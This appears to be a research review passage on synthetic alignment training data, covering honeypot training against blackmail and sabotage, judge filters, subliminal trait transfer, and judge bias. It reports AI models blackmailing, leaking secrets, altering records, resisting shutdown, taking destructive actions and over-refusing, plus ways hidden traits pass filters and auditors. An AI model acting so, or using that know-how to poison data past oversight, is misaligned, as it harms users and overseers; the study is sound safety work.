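In an example the group picked at random, a security architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any automatic defence affecting more than 10% of the network. The rule followed an accident that cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the approval delay, and the architect asks how far to raise the threshold.

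Claude then reviews the draft prompt and a trial response to it, and rewrites the prompt to make it more realistic. Next, it answers the new prompt with part of the constitution in its system prompt. Finally, a new instance of Claude rewrites the answer to fit the constitution more closely. In the finished example, the assistant declines to name a number because the people responsible for the grid should make that decision. It asks what caused the accident, suggests different rules for reversible and irreversible measures, and points out that faster approval might solve the problem without more automation.

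This dataset matched the result of the 85-million-token honeypot set with 3 million tokens, so it was about 28 times as efficient. The group then removed the two rewriting steps, one at a time.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, judge filter only | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, sampled under values statement, then filtered | 29 million | about 3% |
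| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, full pipeline | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, prompts not rewritten | – | 2% |
| Difficult advice, responses not rewritten | – | 19% |

The difference between 1% and 2% is within the margin of error, but leaving out the response rewrite removed nearly all of the benefit. The post's introduction gives the full pipeline's result as zero, although the nineteenfold reduction it attributes to the response rewrite implies about 1%.

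### What the ablations isolate

The response ablation is the cleanest comparison in the post. Both versions used the same prompt pipeline and the same instructions for the first answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 did all the writing. The group chose Sonnet 4 over the larger Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misbehaviour. The student was also Claude Sonnet 4, so the improvement did not depend on a stronger teacher. The steps listed for this dataset include no judge.

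Claude wrote even the unrevised answers with part of the constitution in view. Sampling under instructions brought the rate to 3% on honeypot prompts but left it at 19%, close to where it started, on advice prompts. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the instructions and the amounts of data differed. Still, they suggest that moderately good responses are enough when the training scenarios resemble the test, and that response quality matters much more when they do not.

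It is harder to tell what the rewrite changed. The reviser could add considerations, correct bad advice, improve the argument, lengthen the answer or alter its tone, and it probably did several of these at once. Kutasov's group believes that explaining values matters most, or in their words, "the reasons matter more than the actions". The honeypot results fit that view, because the responses sampled under a values statement showed the same good conduct with more ethical reasoning. But the results would also fit if students learn more from longer or better-written responses. A developer could separate these explanations by having a model polish the same answers to the length of the rewrites without showing it the constitution.

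The comparison of 3 million tokens with 85 million changes even more variables. The smaller set, which consists of advice, has different prompts, gives the dilemma to a different party, uses conversation instead of tools, and has revised responses. The comparison therefore can't show how much each difference contributes to the advice set's efficiency.

The honeypot sets have the advantage of resembling the test more closely, which makes the advice set's result more impressive. However, the advice set was not wholly independent of the tests, since its pipeline began from a description of the failure they measure. The group also used the tests to compare many versions of its datasets, and the best of many scores tends to overstate how good that version is. This effect would not explain a difference as large as 19% against 1%, but it might explain the ranking of versions that scored 1%, 2% and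 3%.

The prompt ablation shows only that polishing the prompts made little difference to conduct in three fictional scenarios, which researchers had also written with care. The result could differ for messages from real users.

### The broader assessment and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic also runs an automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour than the three tests. On an older version of it, the student trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the students trained on the 30-million-token and 85-million-token honeypot sets. Kutasov's group concludes that honeypot training lowered the measured rate without reducing misbehaviour on the broader assessment, and calls such training risky because it makes the remaining problem harder to detect.

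The released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on the generated honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. These models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4. Anthropic states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but the test was close to Haiku 4.5's training data, so that model's score may not show how it behaves in other situations.

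A later Anthropic study explored simulated deployments beyond the original blackmail scenarios and found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy. Good results on the blackmail scenarios had not ruled out any of these behaviours.

### Documents, reinforcement learning and the group's own caveats

The group got further improvements from documents that Claude drafted, rewrote, and finally scored and filtered. A large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on stories about admirable AI systems, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The group thinks that a model in an unfamiliar situation relies on what it learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of which come from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved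 more often in the research-sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

These effects also lasted through some further training. The group took four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on constitutional documents, and trained each with reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The versions that started out better behaved stayed better behaved. In a separate experiment, adding unused tools and more varied system prompts to the reinforcement-learning tasks made the honeypot scores improve somewhat faster.

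Kutasov's group does not claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models, and cannot say how the methods scale. They do not fully understand why some of the methods work, and warn that details of Anthropic's infrastructure may affect the results in ways they haven't documented. Their tests cover a limited set of failures, so a score of zero does not guarantee safety.

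### Judges that read the policy and the reasoning

Deliberative alignment combined instructed sampling with a filter in 2024, using a scoring model that was given the safety policy. OpenAI started from a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, with no safety data, and after SFT used the same scoring model to guide reinforcement learning. The resulting model, o1, resisted more attempts to extract harmful content than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison was between finished models and did not vary the filter, so it does not separate the filter's effect from that of the rest of the procedure.

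The filter carried over into GPT-5, but Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) changed what counts as a good answer in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The older instructions had the model either comply or refuse, while the new ones also let it give general guidance within the policy.

In a controlled comparison, two models had the same architecture and amount of safety training, and differed only in the kind of training. The model trained with the new approach was safer on ambiguous requests. On malicious requests, its safe answers were also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale. A filter that checks only for safety would pass both a bare refusal and a useful partial answer. The difference in helpfulness therefore had to come from the instructions to the generator and from the reinforcement-learning reward, which multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score.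 The experiment changed both, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The only figures on removing the filter from this kind of pipeline come from a forum comment by williawa about small deliberative-alignment experiments. Before any filtering, the model's reasoning mentioned the relevant part of the policy 80–90% of the time. A student trained on that unfiltered data in single exchanges might mention the policy in only half of the relevant cases in longer conversations, compared with about 90% when the data was filtered. The comment gives no model, sample size or test, so these figures deserve little weight, but they are what one would expect if a filter strengthens whatever it checks. The filter in these experiments checked the reasoning, whereas Anthropic's judge checked only the action.

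### Holding the generator fixed and varying the filter

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *STAR-1*. They collected about 41,000 harmful requests and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answer each one with a written safety policy in its prompt. GPT-4o scored the reasoning and answer from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the relevant rules, and soundness of reasoning. About 6% of the examples (2,368) scored 10 on all three. They reduced these to 1,000, keeping a balance of topics and sources, and compared them with 1,000 examples with middling scores.

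A student model with 1.5 billion parameters gave safe responses 35.8% of the time before training, 76.0% after training on the middling examples, and 90.3% after training on the high-scoring ones. For a student model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 45.4%, 83.9% and 93.3%. The stricter filter helped, but training on the middling examples produced 74% of the full improvement in the smaller model and 80% in the larger one. Most of the benefit therefore came from having DeepSeek-R1 write responses when given the policy.

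Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of response quality. Each request had only one response, so keeping the high-scoring responses also changed the mix of requests, probably towards easier ones.

The collection also contained only harmful requests, which filtering could not correct, and the trained models began refusing harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. Adding up to 915 harmless requests with suitable answers raised the share of such requests that two models accepted from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered their average safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%.

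Wang's group also tested whether reasons matter, by deleting the reasoning from the training examples and keeping the final answers. In reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, the safety of the 1.5-billion-parameter student dropped from 90.3% to 54.1%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter student from 94.6% to 89.5%. Ordinary chat models showed the opposite effect: one with 8 billion parameters reached 97.7% when trained on answers alone, compared with 91.4% when the reasoning was included. The results for reasoning models support the view of Kutasov's group, but those for chat models count against applying it everywhere. Neither set of results settles the question for Claude, because Anthropic's datasets had separate reasoning turned off and put the explanation in the reply itself.

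### Selecting for one measurable attribute

An older experiment shows how much filtering can achieve when software can measure the target directly. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, sampled several responses to each prompt and trained on the longest, the one with the most varied vocabulary, or the least toxic. As a control, they trained on a random response from the same candidates. The table gives their results when all the candidates came from a single model. Length is in tokens. Toxicity is the score of the most toxic of several continuations, and lower is better.

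| Student | Attribute | Before | Random choice | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | Length | 196 | 184 | 211 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Length | 148 | 290 | 313 |
| LLaMa2-7B | Variety of vocabulary | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Variety of vocabulary | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| LLaMa2-7B | Toxicity | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Toxicity | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |

Mixtral's answers doubled in length, but training on randomly chosen responses accounts for nearly all of that change, and selection added only 23 tokens. Without the random control, the whole increase would look like an effect of selection. For toxicity, selection accounts for the improvement, since random responses made Mixtral slightly worse and selected ones made it much better. Anthropic's fall from 22% to 15% would be easier to interpret beside a similar control, a student trained on unfiltered responses to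 the same scenarios.

Selection did not always have the intended effect. When five different models supplied the candidates, LLaMa2-7B wrote longer answers after training on randomly chosen responses (344 tokens) than after training on the longest ones (326). Using more candidates per prompt increased vocabulary variety but not length.

Shimabucoro and colleagues acknowledge that selecting for one attribute may have changed others that they didn't monitor. This may have happened in one of their examples, where the student trained for low toxicity was asked to continue an angry political rant but declined and recommended respectful dialogue. A refusal usually has low toxicity, so a filter for low toxicity can also teach refusal.

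Selection reduced toxicity much more than filtering reduced misbehaviour in Anthropic's first experiment. One likely reason is that the selector compared several candidates on a fine scale, while Anthropic's judge only passed or failed each response, and most responses would probably have passed.

### Finding the prompts where instructions matter

A student learns little from a good response to a prompt it already handles well. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses this idea to filter prompts. The student answers each prompt without the safety policy, and the method compares the probability the student gives to that answer with the probability it gives to an answer written under the policy. The method keeps the prompts where the policy makes the largest difference. This addresses the weakness of Anthropic's first dataset, which was mostly text the student would have written anyway.

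Maiya and colleagues use the same contrast in training. For each persona, a separate teacher model answers with the persona's written description in its prompt, while the student answers without it. Direct preference optimisation then raises the probability of the teacher's answer relative to the student's. A second stage uses SFT on the student's reflections about its new character and on its conversations with itself. The group gave the models pairs of traits to choose between and ranked about 150 traits by how often each model expressed them. The rankings of three models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 afterwards, so the models had moved towards the same character. The persona's description drove that change, and no judge was needed to select the best responses.

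### Repairing failures instead of discarding them

*GR-SAP* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing filtering with rewriting. To preserve a model's safety training during later fine-tuning, the method has the model generate safety prompts and answers and adds them to the new training data. A separate safety model flags unsafe answers. Revising those answers led to better safety than removing them. Filtering also leaves fewer hard prompts in the data, so part of revision's advantage may come from the prompts it keeps.

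*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) applies the idea to emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in many others. The paper uses a model to replace bad answers in the training data with corrected ones. In one test with medical data, misalignment was 3.5 percentage points lower when a judge chose which answers to rewrite than when they were chosen by their existing labels.

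The paper also compares two kinds of rewriter, one given safety instructions and one given neutral instructions. When the replacements came from outside the harmful domain, the rates of misalignment differed by only 0.85 points, which the researchers had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. This comparison is close to the control missing from the difficult-advice experiment, and it suggests that rewriting can help even when the rewriter isn't told which values to express. However, undoing the effect of bad examples may be easier than teaching a model to resist temptation, so the constitution may still have been essential to Anthropic's result.

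## Experiments on traits that survive filtering

Training data can pass inspection and still give a student model an unwanted disposition. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, deleted the harmful steps from a set of training examples and found that a student trained on the remaining steps misbehaved as often as one trained on the originals.

### Deleting the harmful steps

Dixit's student model was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each training set held about 1,000 agent trajectories. A trajectory recorded a task, then the agent's tool calls and their results, with no written reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the adversarial set under instructions to include in every trajectory an obstacle and a command that cleared it, such as shutting down another program. In one example, an agent analysing students' test results finds that an unrelated program is using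 a lot of processing power and lowers that program's priority.

Gemini then deleted the harmful steps and any reference to their results, and left the rest unchanged. For comparison, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote trajectories without being asked for obstacles. ToolACE, a public dataset of tool use, was another control. The test measured how often the model leaked confidential information in 1,000 runs. It came from the *Agentic misalignment* suite, which was also the source of the blackmail scenario that Kutasov's group used.

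| Training data | Generator | Leaking |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | – | 7.3% |
| Benign from the start | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Benign from the start | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Adversarial, harmful steps deleted | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.6% |
| Adversarial | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.9% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the harmful steps are shown, and this has a negligible effect. Neither the edited set nor Gemini's benign set contains harmful steps, so the nine-point difference between them must come from something the adversarial instructions left in the rest of each trajectory.

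Dixit concludes that the disposition is spread through the whole trajectory, but the signal could simply come from what the editing kept or removed. The editing instructions kept the system prompt word for word, including its list of all the tools from the original version. These could include tools for checking system resources or access rights, which the benign set's instructions did not ask for. Deleting steps also shortens a trajectory and may leave gaps in it. A check of the tool names found nothing suspicious, and Dixit leaves open whether the signal lies in the wording of the calls or in their order.

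Gemini and Claude generated the two benign sets from the same tasks and instructions, so comparing the sets isolates the effect of the generator. The difference of 4.5 points only just exceeds sampling error. Gemini's benign set raised the rate of leaking by 10.9 points, more than half of the 20.3-point increase from the adversarial set, even though nobody had asked for the benign data to be adversarial. The ToolACE result suggests that a little of this increase comes from training on tool use of any kind, but ToolACE differs from the other sets in too many ways to show more than that.

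This filter removed individual steps and kept the rest of each example. A judge that accepts or rejects whole examples, like most of those described so far, would have had to reject nearly every adversarial trajectory, because the instructions called for a harmful step in each one. The experiment therefore shows more about the risk of editing bad examples than about the risk of selecting good ones.

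Each evaluation also used only one prompt. A thousand runs measure the rate for that prompt precisely, but another scenario might change the rates or even their order. The damage was also narrow. Blackmail stayed below 3% in every model, no model schemed in a separate set of tests, and general safety benchmarks declined by similar amounts whichever dataset the student had trained on.

### An agent that learned to delete

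Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, discarded whole examples. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to favour deletion, using 150 tasks for which deletion was the right response. They then used this model to generate 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. A filter dropped every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 word patterns, including forms of "remove", "clean" and "discard". They then trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining plans. One of these plans was to record the results of a load test with a reporting tool.

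The test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which the agent could delete something or choose a milder action like archiving it. Without further training, the model chose a destructive action first in 1.2% of trials. The students averaged 35.5% across three training runs, with individual rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%.

Part of this increase was unrelated to a preference for deletion. Students of a generator trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%. Students of a generator trained on the original 150 tasks, with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one, reached 6.9%. Dang's group explains that short plans teach a student to commit to an action immediately, and some of those actions are destructive.

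A second test, in which the agent could investigate before acting and its tool calls took effect, gave better evidence that the students had picked up the generator's preference. Both kinds of control student now stayed close to the untrained model. The biased generator's students still acted destructively first in 24.9% of episodes, against 4.9% for the reversible-tool control, and destroyed something in 33.9%, against 11.2% for that control and 6.4% for the untrained model.

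The group also added an auditor, a language model instructed to flag any hint of destruction or disposal. It caught all five destructive test cases that contained none of the filter's keywords, and passed all three harmless ones. On the training data it removed 1 of 1,200 trajectories. Average transfer rose to 41.8% after the audit, but the increase is probably noise. In one of the three runs, removing the single flagged plan and retraining raised transfer from 8.8% to 27.8%. With so much variation, three runs were also too few to detect a modest benefit from the audit. The firmer result is that a capable auditor found almost nothing to remove from data that changed the student's behaviour.

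Dang and colleagues looked for what carried the preference by comparing the biased generator's plans with the original model's. The biased generator wrote about 9 to 14 words per plan and the original model about 65, so a simple word-counting classifier could separate the two sets perfectly. But the control generators wrote in the same terse style, and their students behaved well in the second test. The biased generator's visible choices were also slightly milder than the reversible-tool control's, so copying them should have made the student more careful.

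The filter itself may have passed some information about the preference to the students. It removed 39% to 84% of the biased generator's plans but almost none of the controls' plans, and in one run only 22 of the 60 prompts still had a plan. The missing prompts were presumably those where the generator tended to choose deletion, so their absence could convey the preference even if none of the remaining plans showed it. This can't be the whole explanation, because in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters the filter kept most of the data and the students still acquired the preference.

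When a prompt explicitly forbade destruction, students obeyed in at least 97% of trials in nearly every condition. A generator trained to delete only after a trigger phrase did not pass this conditional behaviour on to its students, although its training had been weaker.

### How a trait might travel

Trait transfer means that a student acquires a disposition of the generator or judge that is not visible in any single training example. The best-known form is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a generator that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers, then discarded any response that contained anything but numbers. A student trained on the remaining responses became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass through a judge's scores.

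A trait that doesn't affect the judge's verdict stays in the data, as the theory of filtering predicts. A judge that checks lists of numbers for references to owls has no basis for preferring one list over another, so any slight bias in the numbers remains.

Such a tilt can be far too small to see in one example and still be large across a dataset. Suppose that a generator writes response y to prompt x under a hidden instruction s. Averaged over its responses, the difference

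log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | x)

is a KL divergence, which is never negative. If the average is 0.01, a single response gives a reader practically no evidence that the instruction existed. Ten thousand responses give a combined log-likelihood ratio of about 100, which is overwhelming. A student that starts to behave as if it had received the instruction therefore fits the whole dataset better. Context distillation, in which a developer deletes the instructions before training, relies on the same effect. In trait transfer, the disposition is one that the developer did not mean to teach.

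The student could also fit the numbers by learning the shifted frequencies directly, without acquiring the trait. Cloud's group proved a theorem about why it might move towards the generator instead, and a short calculation gives the idea. Let the student start with weights θ and the generator have weights θ + δ, where δ is small. On a given input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJδ. The dot product of this step with δ is a positive multiple of |Jδ|², so the step never leads away from the generator, whatever the input is about. The argument assumes that the two models share starting weights, that δ is small, and that the trait lies in the generator's weights and not in its prompt.

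Researchers have proposed several explanations of what happens inside language models. In Zur and colleagues' account, called token entanglement, a model has far more tokens than internal dimensions for telling them apart, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some unrelated numbers, and training on those numbers makes "owl" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues emphasise divergence tokens, the few positions in a sequence where generators with different preferences would produce different continuations. The two accounts are compatible, since entanglement could determine which continuation is produced at those positions.

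*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a system prompt about owls acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a vector pointing the same way. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tested this idea by adding such a vector directly to the generator's activity. The student's activity shifted in the same direction, most strongly around the layers where they had added the vector. This is good evidence for their set-up, but a prompt or a fine-tuned habit may work less neatly.

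The part of the data that carries a trait may also differ between models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a biased generator's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. In small Pythia models, these random lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer. In OLMo models they produced only 5–36%, so more of the signal in those models must have come from the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

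A trait can pass through a filter in many more ways when the data is ordinary prose. Draganov and colleagues had generators with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answer everyday instructions. They then used keywords and a judge told what to look for to remove answers that mentioned the subject. Students trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, an effect the researchers called phantom transfer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found faint traces of the preference in this data, which human readers and model judges can often identify. In such cases, the filter may simply have missed something visible.

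### The role of LoRA and of context

Most of these experiments trained the student with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W₀ the result is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the update. The rank r limits how many independent directions the update can have. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and has no such limit.

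Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran about 10,000 experiments and concluded that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, where the student named cats in 39% of answers, compared with 9.5% before training. It named them in about 11% of answers at rank 2 and 1.4% at rank 128. Preferences for other animals peaked at higher ranks, and a preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning.

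The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt. With Qwen's default system prompt, it mentioned them in 0.9%. In other students, switching off the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt removed most of the effect. The preference seems to have become tied to words that appeared in every training example.

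This is only partly reassuring for a developer. A trait that appears only under a familiar system prompt could be absent from a test that uses a different prompt but present in the product, where the prompt may match the training data. Changing the context also didn't reliably suppress the trait. For owls, moving the default text from the system prompt to the start of the user's message raised the rate to as much as 58%, from at most 21% with the text in its usual place.

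Feng and Springer's group has since corrected the finding about rank. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate throughout, and low ranks needed a higher one. When the group tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer declined steadily as rank increased from 1. With about 25,800 training examples, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

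LoRA and full fine-tuning do differ at that scale, but only in degree. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference when the dataset was orders of magnitude larger than for rank 2. Tang and colleagues found transfer under full fine-tuning in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and Morgulis and Hewitt found it with their steered generators. Since more unique examples strengthen the effect, large production datasets could offset the weaker transfer under full fine-tuning.

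Both agent studies used LoRA, Dixit at rank 32 and Dang's group mostly at rank 16. Neither tested full fine-tuning, so the rates they report may not hold for developers who train all the weights.

### Different model families

Early results suggested that trait transfer requires shared starting weights, in which case using a generator from another family would prevent it. In the experiments by Cloud's group that Anthropic summarised in 2025, training on numbers generated by one base model did not reliably change a student built on another. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because both came from the same checkpoint.

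*Beyond Owls* (2026) finds a similar limit on the transfer of a skill. A model was trained to count letters and reached 97.6% accuracy. It then answered unrelated instructions, and a student, another copy of the original model, was trained on those answers. In the most effective set-up, the student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points. A student from another model family, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, about the same as the 9.3% of a control trained on an ordinary model's answers.

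Tang and colleagues detected weak transfer between model families. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the target animal more than every control student did. When the training data were numbers generated by the same model, 97% of Pythia students were affected, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% were affected and the median increase was 2.5 points. These are small models without instruction training, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's language.

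The agent study provides limited evidence for transfer between model families. When a Qwen student learned from a Llama generator, its destructive rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, although one of three runs ended well below the starting rate. In Llama, terse plans from a generator trained on random tasks produced a larger increase, of 15.2 points. The study had no such control for Qwen, so the terse format alone could account for the entire 9.3-point increase.

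In Dixit's experiments, data from Gemini and Claude raised leaking by 6 to 20 points, although neither model shares starting weights with Llama as far as anyone outside the companies knows. A hidden numerical signature is unlikely to explain effects of that size between model families. The trajectories more plausibly contained readable patterns that an action-by-action filter did not check for, perhaps in which tools the agent chose or how directly it pursued its task. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) similarly notes that transfer between models becomes possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

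Using a generator from a different model family therefore probably removes most of the transfer that depends on shared weights, but it does little about patterns that any model could learn from the text. In behavioural fine-tuning, the generator and the student are often the same model by design, as in the difficult-advice dataset, because that keeps the responses close to the student's own. This also makes transfer that depends on shared weights more likely.

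### Tested mitigations

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, hold the student close to its original behaviour early in training. They minimise

L = L_SFT + λ(t) · KL(original model ‖ student),

with λ at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and falling steadily to zero after that. Across five models trained on numbers, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of the unwanted animal by 3.0 percentage points on average, and the penalty reduced this to 0.2. With worked mathematics solutions as the training data, the increase fell from 3.32 to 0.85 points, while the gain in mathematics accuracy hardly changed (22.2 points instead of 23.0).

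Some results were worse than the averages. Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of its mathematics gain, and Gemma-3-4B kept about a third of the unwanted transfer. Still, the method gave a more consistent balance than paraphrasing the prompts or freezing the early layers. Applying the penalty early worked better than applying it late.

Other penalties have had the opposite effect. Feng and colleagues found that discouraging large weight changes made transfer much stronger, as did a heavier KL penalty in preference training. They suggest that constraining the student favours simple changes that explain the data, and a general fondness for cats is simpler than thousands of small adjustments to digits. They used different penalties from Yanagisawa's group and reported each set-up at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other. But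 a developer can't assume that keeping the student close to its starting point will prevent it from acquiring unwanted traits.

Removing one sign of a bias from the data can cause another to appear. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, identified the character that a biased generator overused most, banned it, and generated the data again. A new overused character or position appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, but never with neutral prompts. After the widest ban, the character frequencies of two differently biased generators were still 81% as far apart as before, but transfer to students fell to a quarter of its earlier level. The amount of bias still visible in the data was a poor guide to how much a student would acquire. Intervening on the internal components that wrote the trait into the generator's output halved the transfer.

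Most of these methods have been tested on favourite animals, where the researchers knew the trait in advance. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that inoculation prompting also requires developers to know, or at least suspect, the trait. They must write an instruction that produces the trait and add it to the training examples, so that the student has less need to learn the trait itself.

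Testing the student can also miss a problem, because the student may not acquire the same trait as the generator. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that it may acquire a related one instead. Dixit's trajectories showed agents interfering with other programs, but the students leaked secrets, which a held-out evaluation for interference would have missed.

### Predicting side effects from the data

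A careful reader might notice patterns that a filter misses. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do this. They had collected thousands of small datasets that read like ordinary training data but changed a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. Anthropic encountered this problem when business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to increase dishonesty. Someone could also exploit such effects to poison a dataset.

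Twenty-five machine-learning researchers each saw some of the study's 64 datasets. For each one, they read ten of about 150 examples, with the option to see the rest, and chose which of eight behaviours the data would produce. The behaviours included resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if in the nineteenth century. Four participants failed an attention check, and the other 21 made 168 predictions.

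The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86%. The chance rate is so high because many datasets produced several of the eight behaviours, and Ye and colleagues counted any of them as correct, a rule they adopted after the study. Under the original rule, which accepted only the behaviour each dataset was meant to produce, the researchers scored 21%, the model scored 57%, and random guessing would have scored 12.5%.

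The model leads under both rules, but the 86% overstates its skill. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered that the student would resist shutdown, and 67% of the datasets did make the student resist shutdown. Giving that answer every time, without reading anything, would have been slightly more accurate than the researchers were.

The task was in some ways harder than reviewing a normal dataset, because the collection favoured data with unexpected effects. The researchers scored 24 points above chance on the datasets that model auditors found easiest, but only 5 points above chance on the hardest. The task was easier in another way, because the researchers chose from a list of eight possibilities, which a reviewer at a company would not have. When an auditor model had to name four possible side effects without a list, it missed the intended side effect for 19% of the full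 collection.

Some of the datasets did not produce their side effect again when the group repeated the training. Some of the side effects that readers failed to predict may therefore have depended on the particular training run, and reading the data could not have revealed them.

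## Experiments on bias introduced by the judge

A judge decides which examples the student is trained on, so a mistake it makes repeatedly becomes a pattern in the training data. Random error makes the acceptance probability a(x, y) more similar for good and bad responses. Systematic preferences make it depend on features other than quality, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. Self-preference raises it for text from the judge's own model or a related one. If the rubric measures the wrong thing, even a judge that applies it perfectly can keep the wrong examples.

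### Random error and panels of judges

If half of a generator's responses are good, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 10% of all responses regardless of content, one in ten of the kept responses will be bad. The good ones kept will still be a fair sample of the generator's good responses, and extra sampling can replace those the judge wrongly dropped.

Judges' real error rates vary widely with the task. *DKL* (Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching models the contents of technical manuals, compared a Llama 3.3 judge's verdicts with those of human experts. The judge agreed with the experts on 97% of the answers a model wrote when given relevant passages, but on only 84% of those it wrote without them. The experts also agreed less with one another about the answers written without passages.

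Agreement was much lower in open-ended comparisons. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two researchers chose the better response in each of 400 pairs and agreed on 266. On those 266, a panel of four open models matched the human choice 57% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have matched 42%. The models were fairly old, but the task was more like judging tone or caution than like checking a fact against a manual.

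The order in which a judge sees two responses can also affect its verdict. When Awuni's group swapped the responses, the panel's judges picked a different winner in 55% of cases, and one judge, Gemma, did so in 79%. Independent random errors could not produce a rate above 50%, so position must have affected the verdicts. In best-of-n selection from one generator, this mostly adds noise, because the order of the samples is arbitrary. However, a pipeline that always lists one generator's response first favours that generator.

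Taking a majority vote would remove most random error if judges made their mistakes independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of items, some of which had also divided the people. Independent votes with these error rates should have given about 94% accuracy, but the panel reached only 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

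The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. Much of what looks like random error in one judge is therefore an error that other judges share. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. About half of these mistakes were wrongly answering "contradiction", which was the correct label for only a sixth of the items. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

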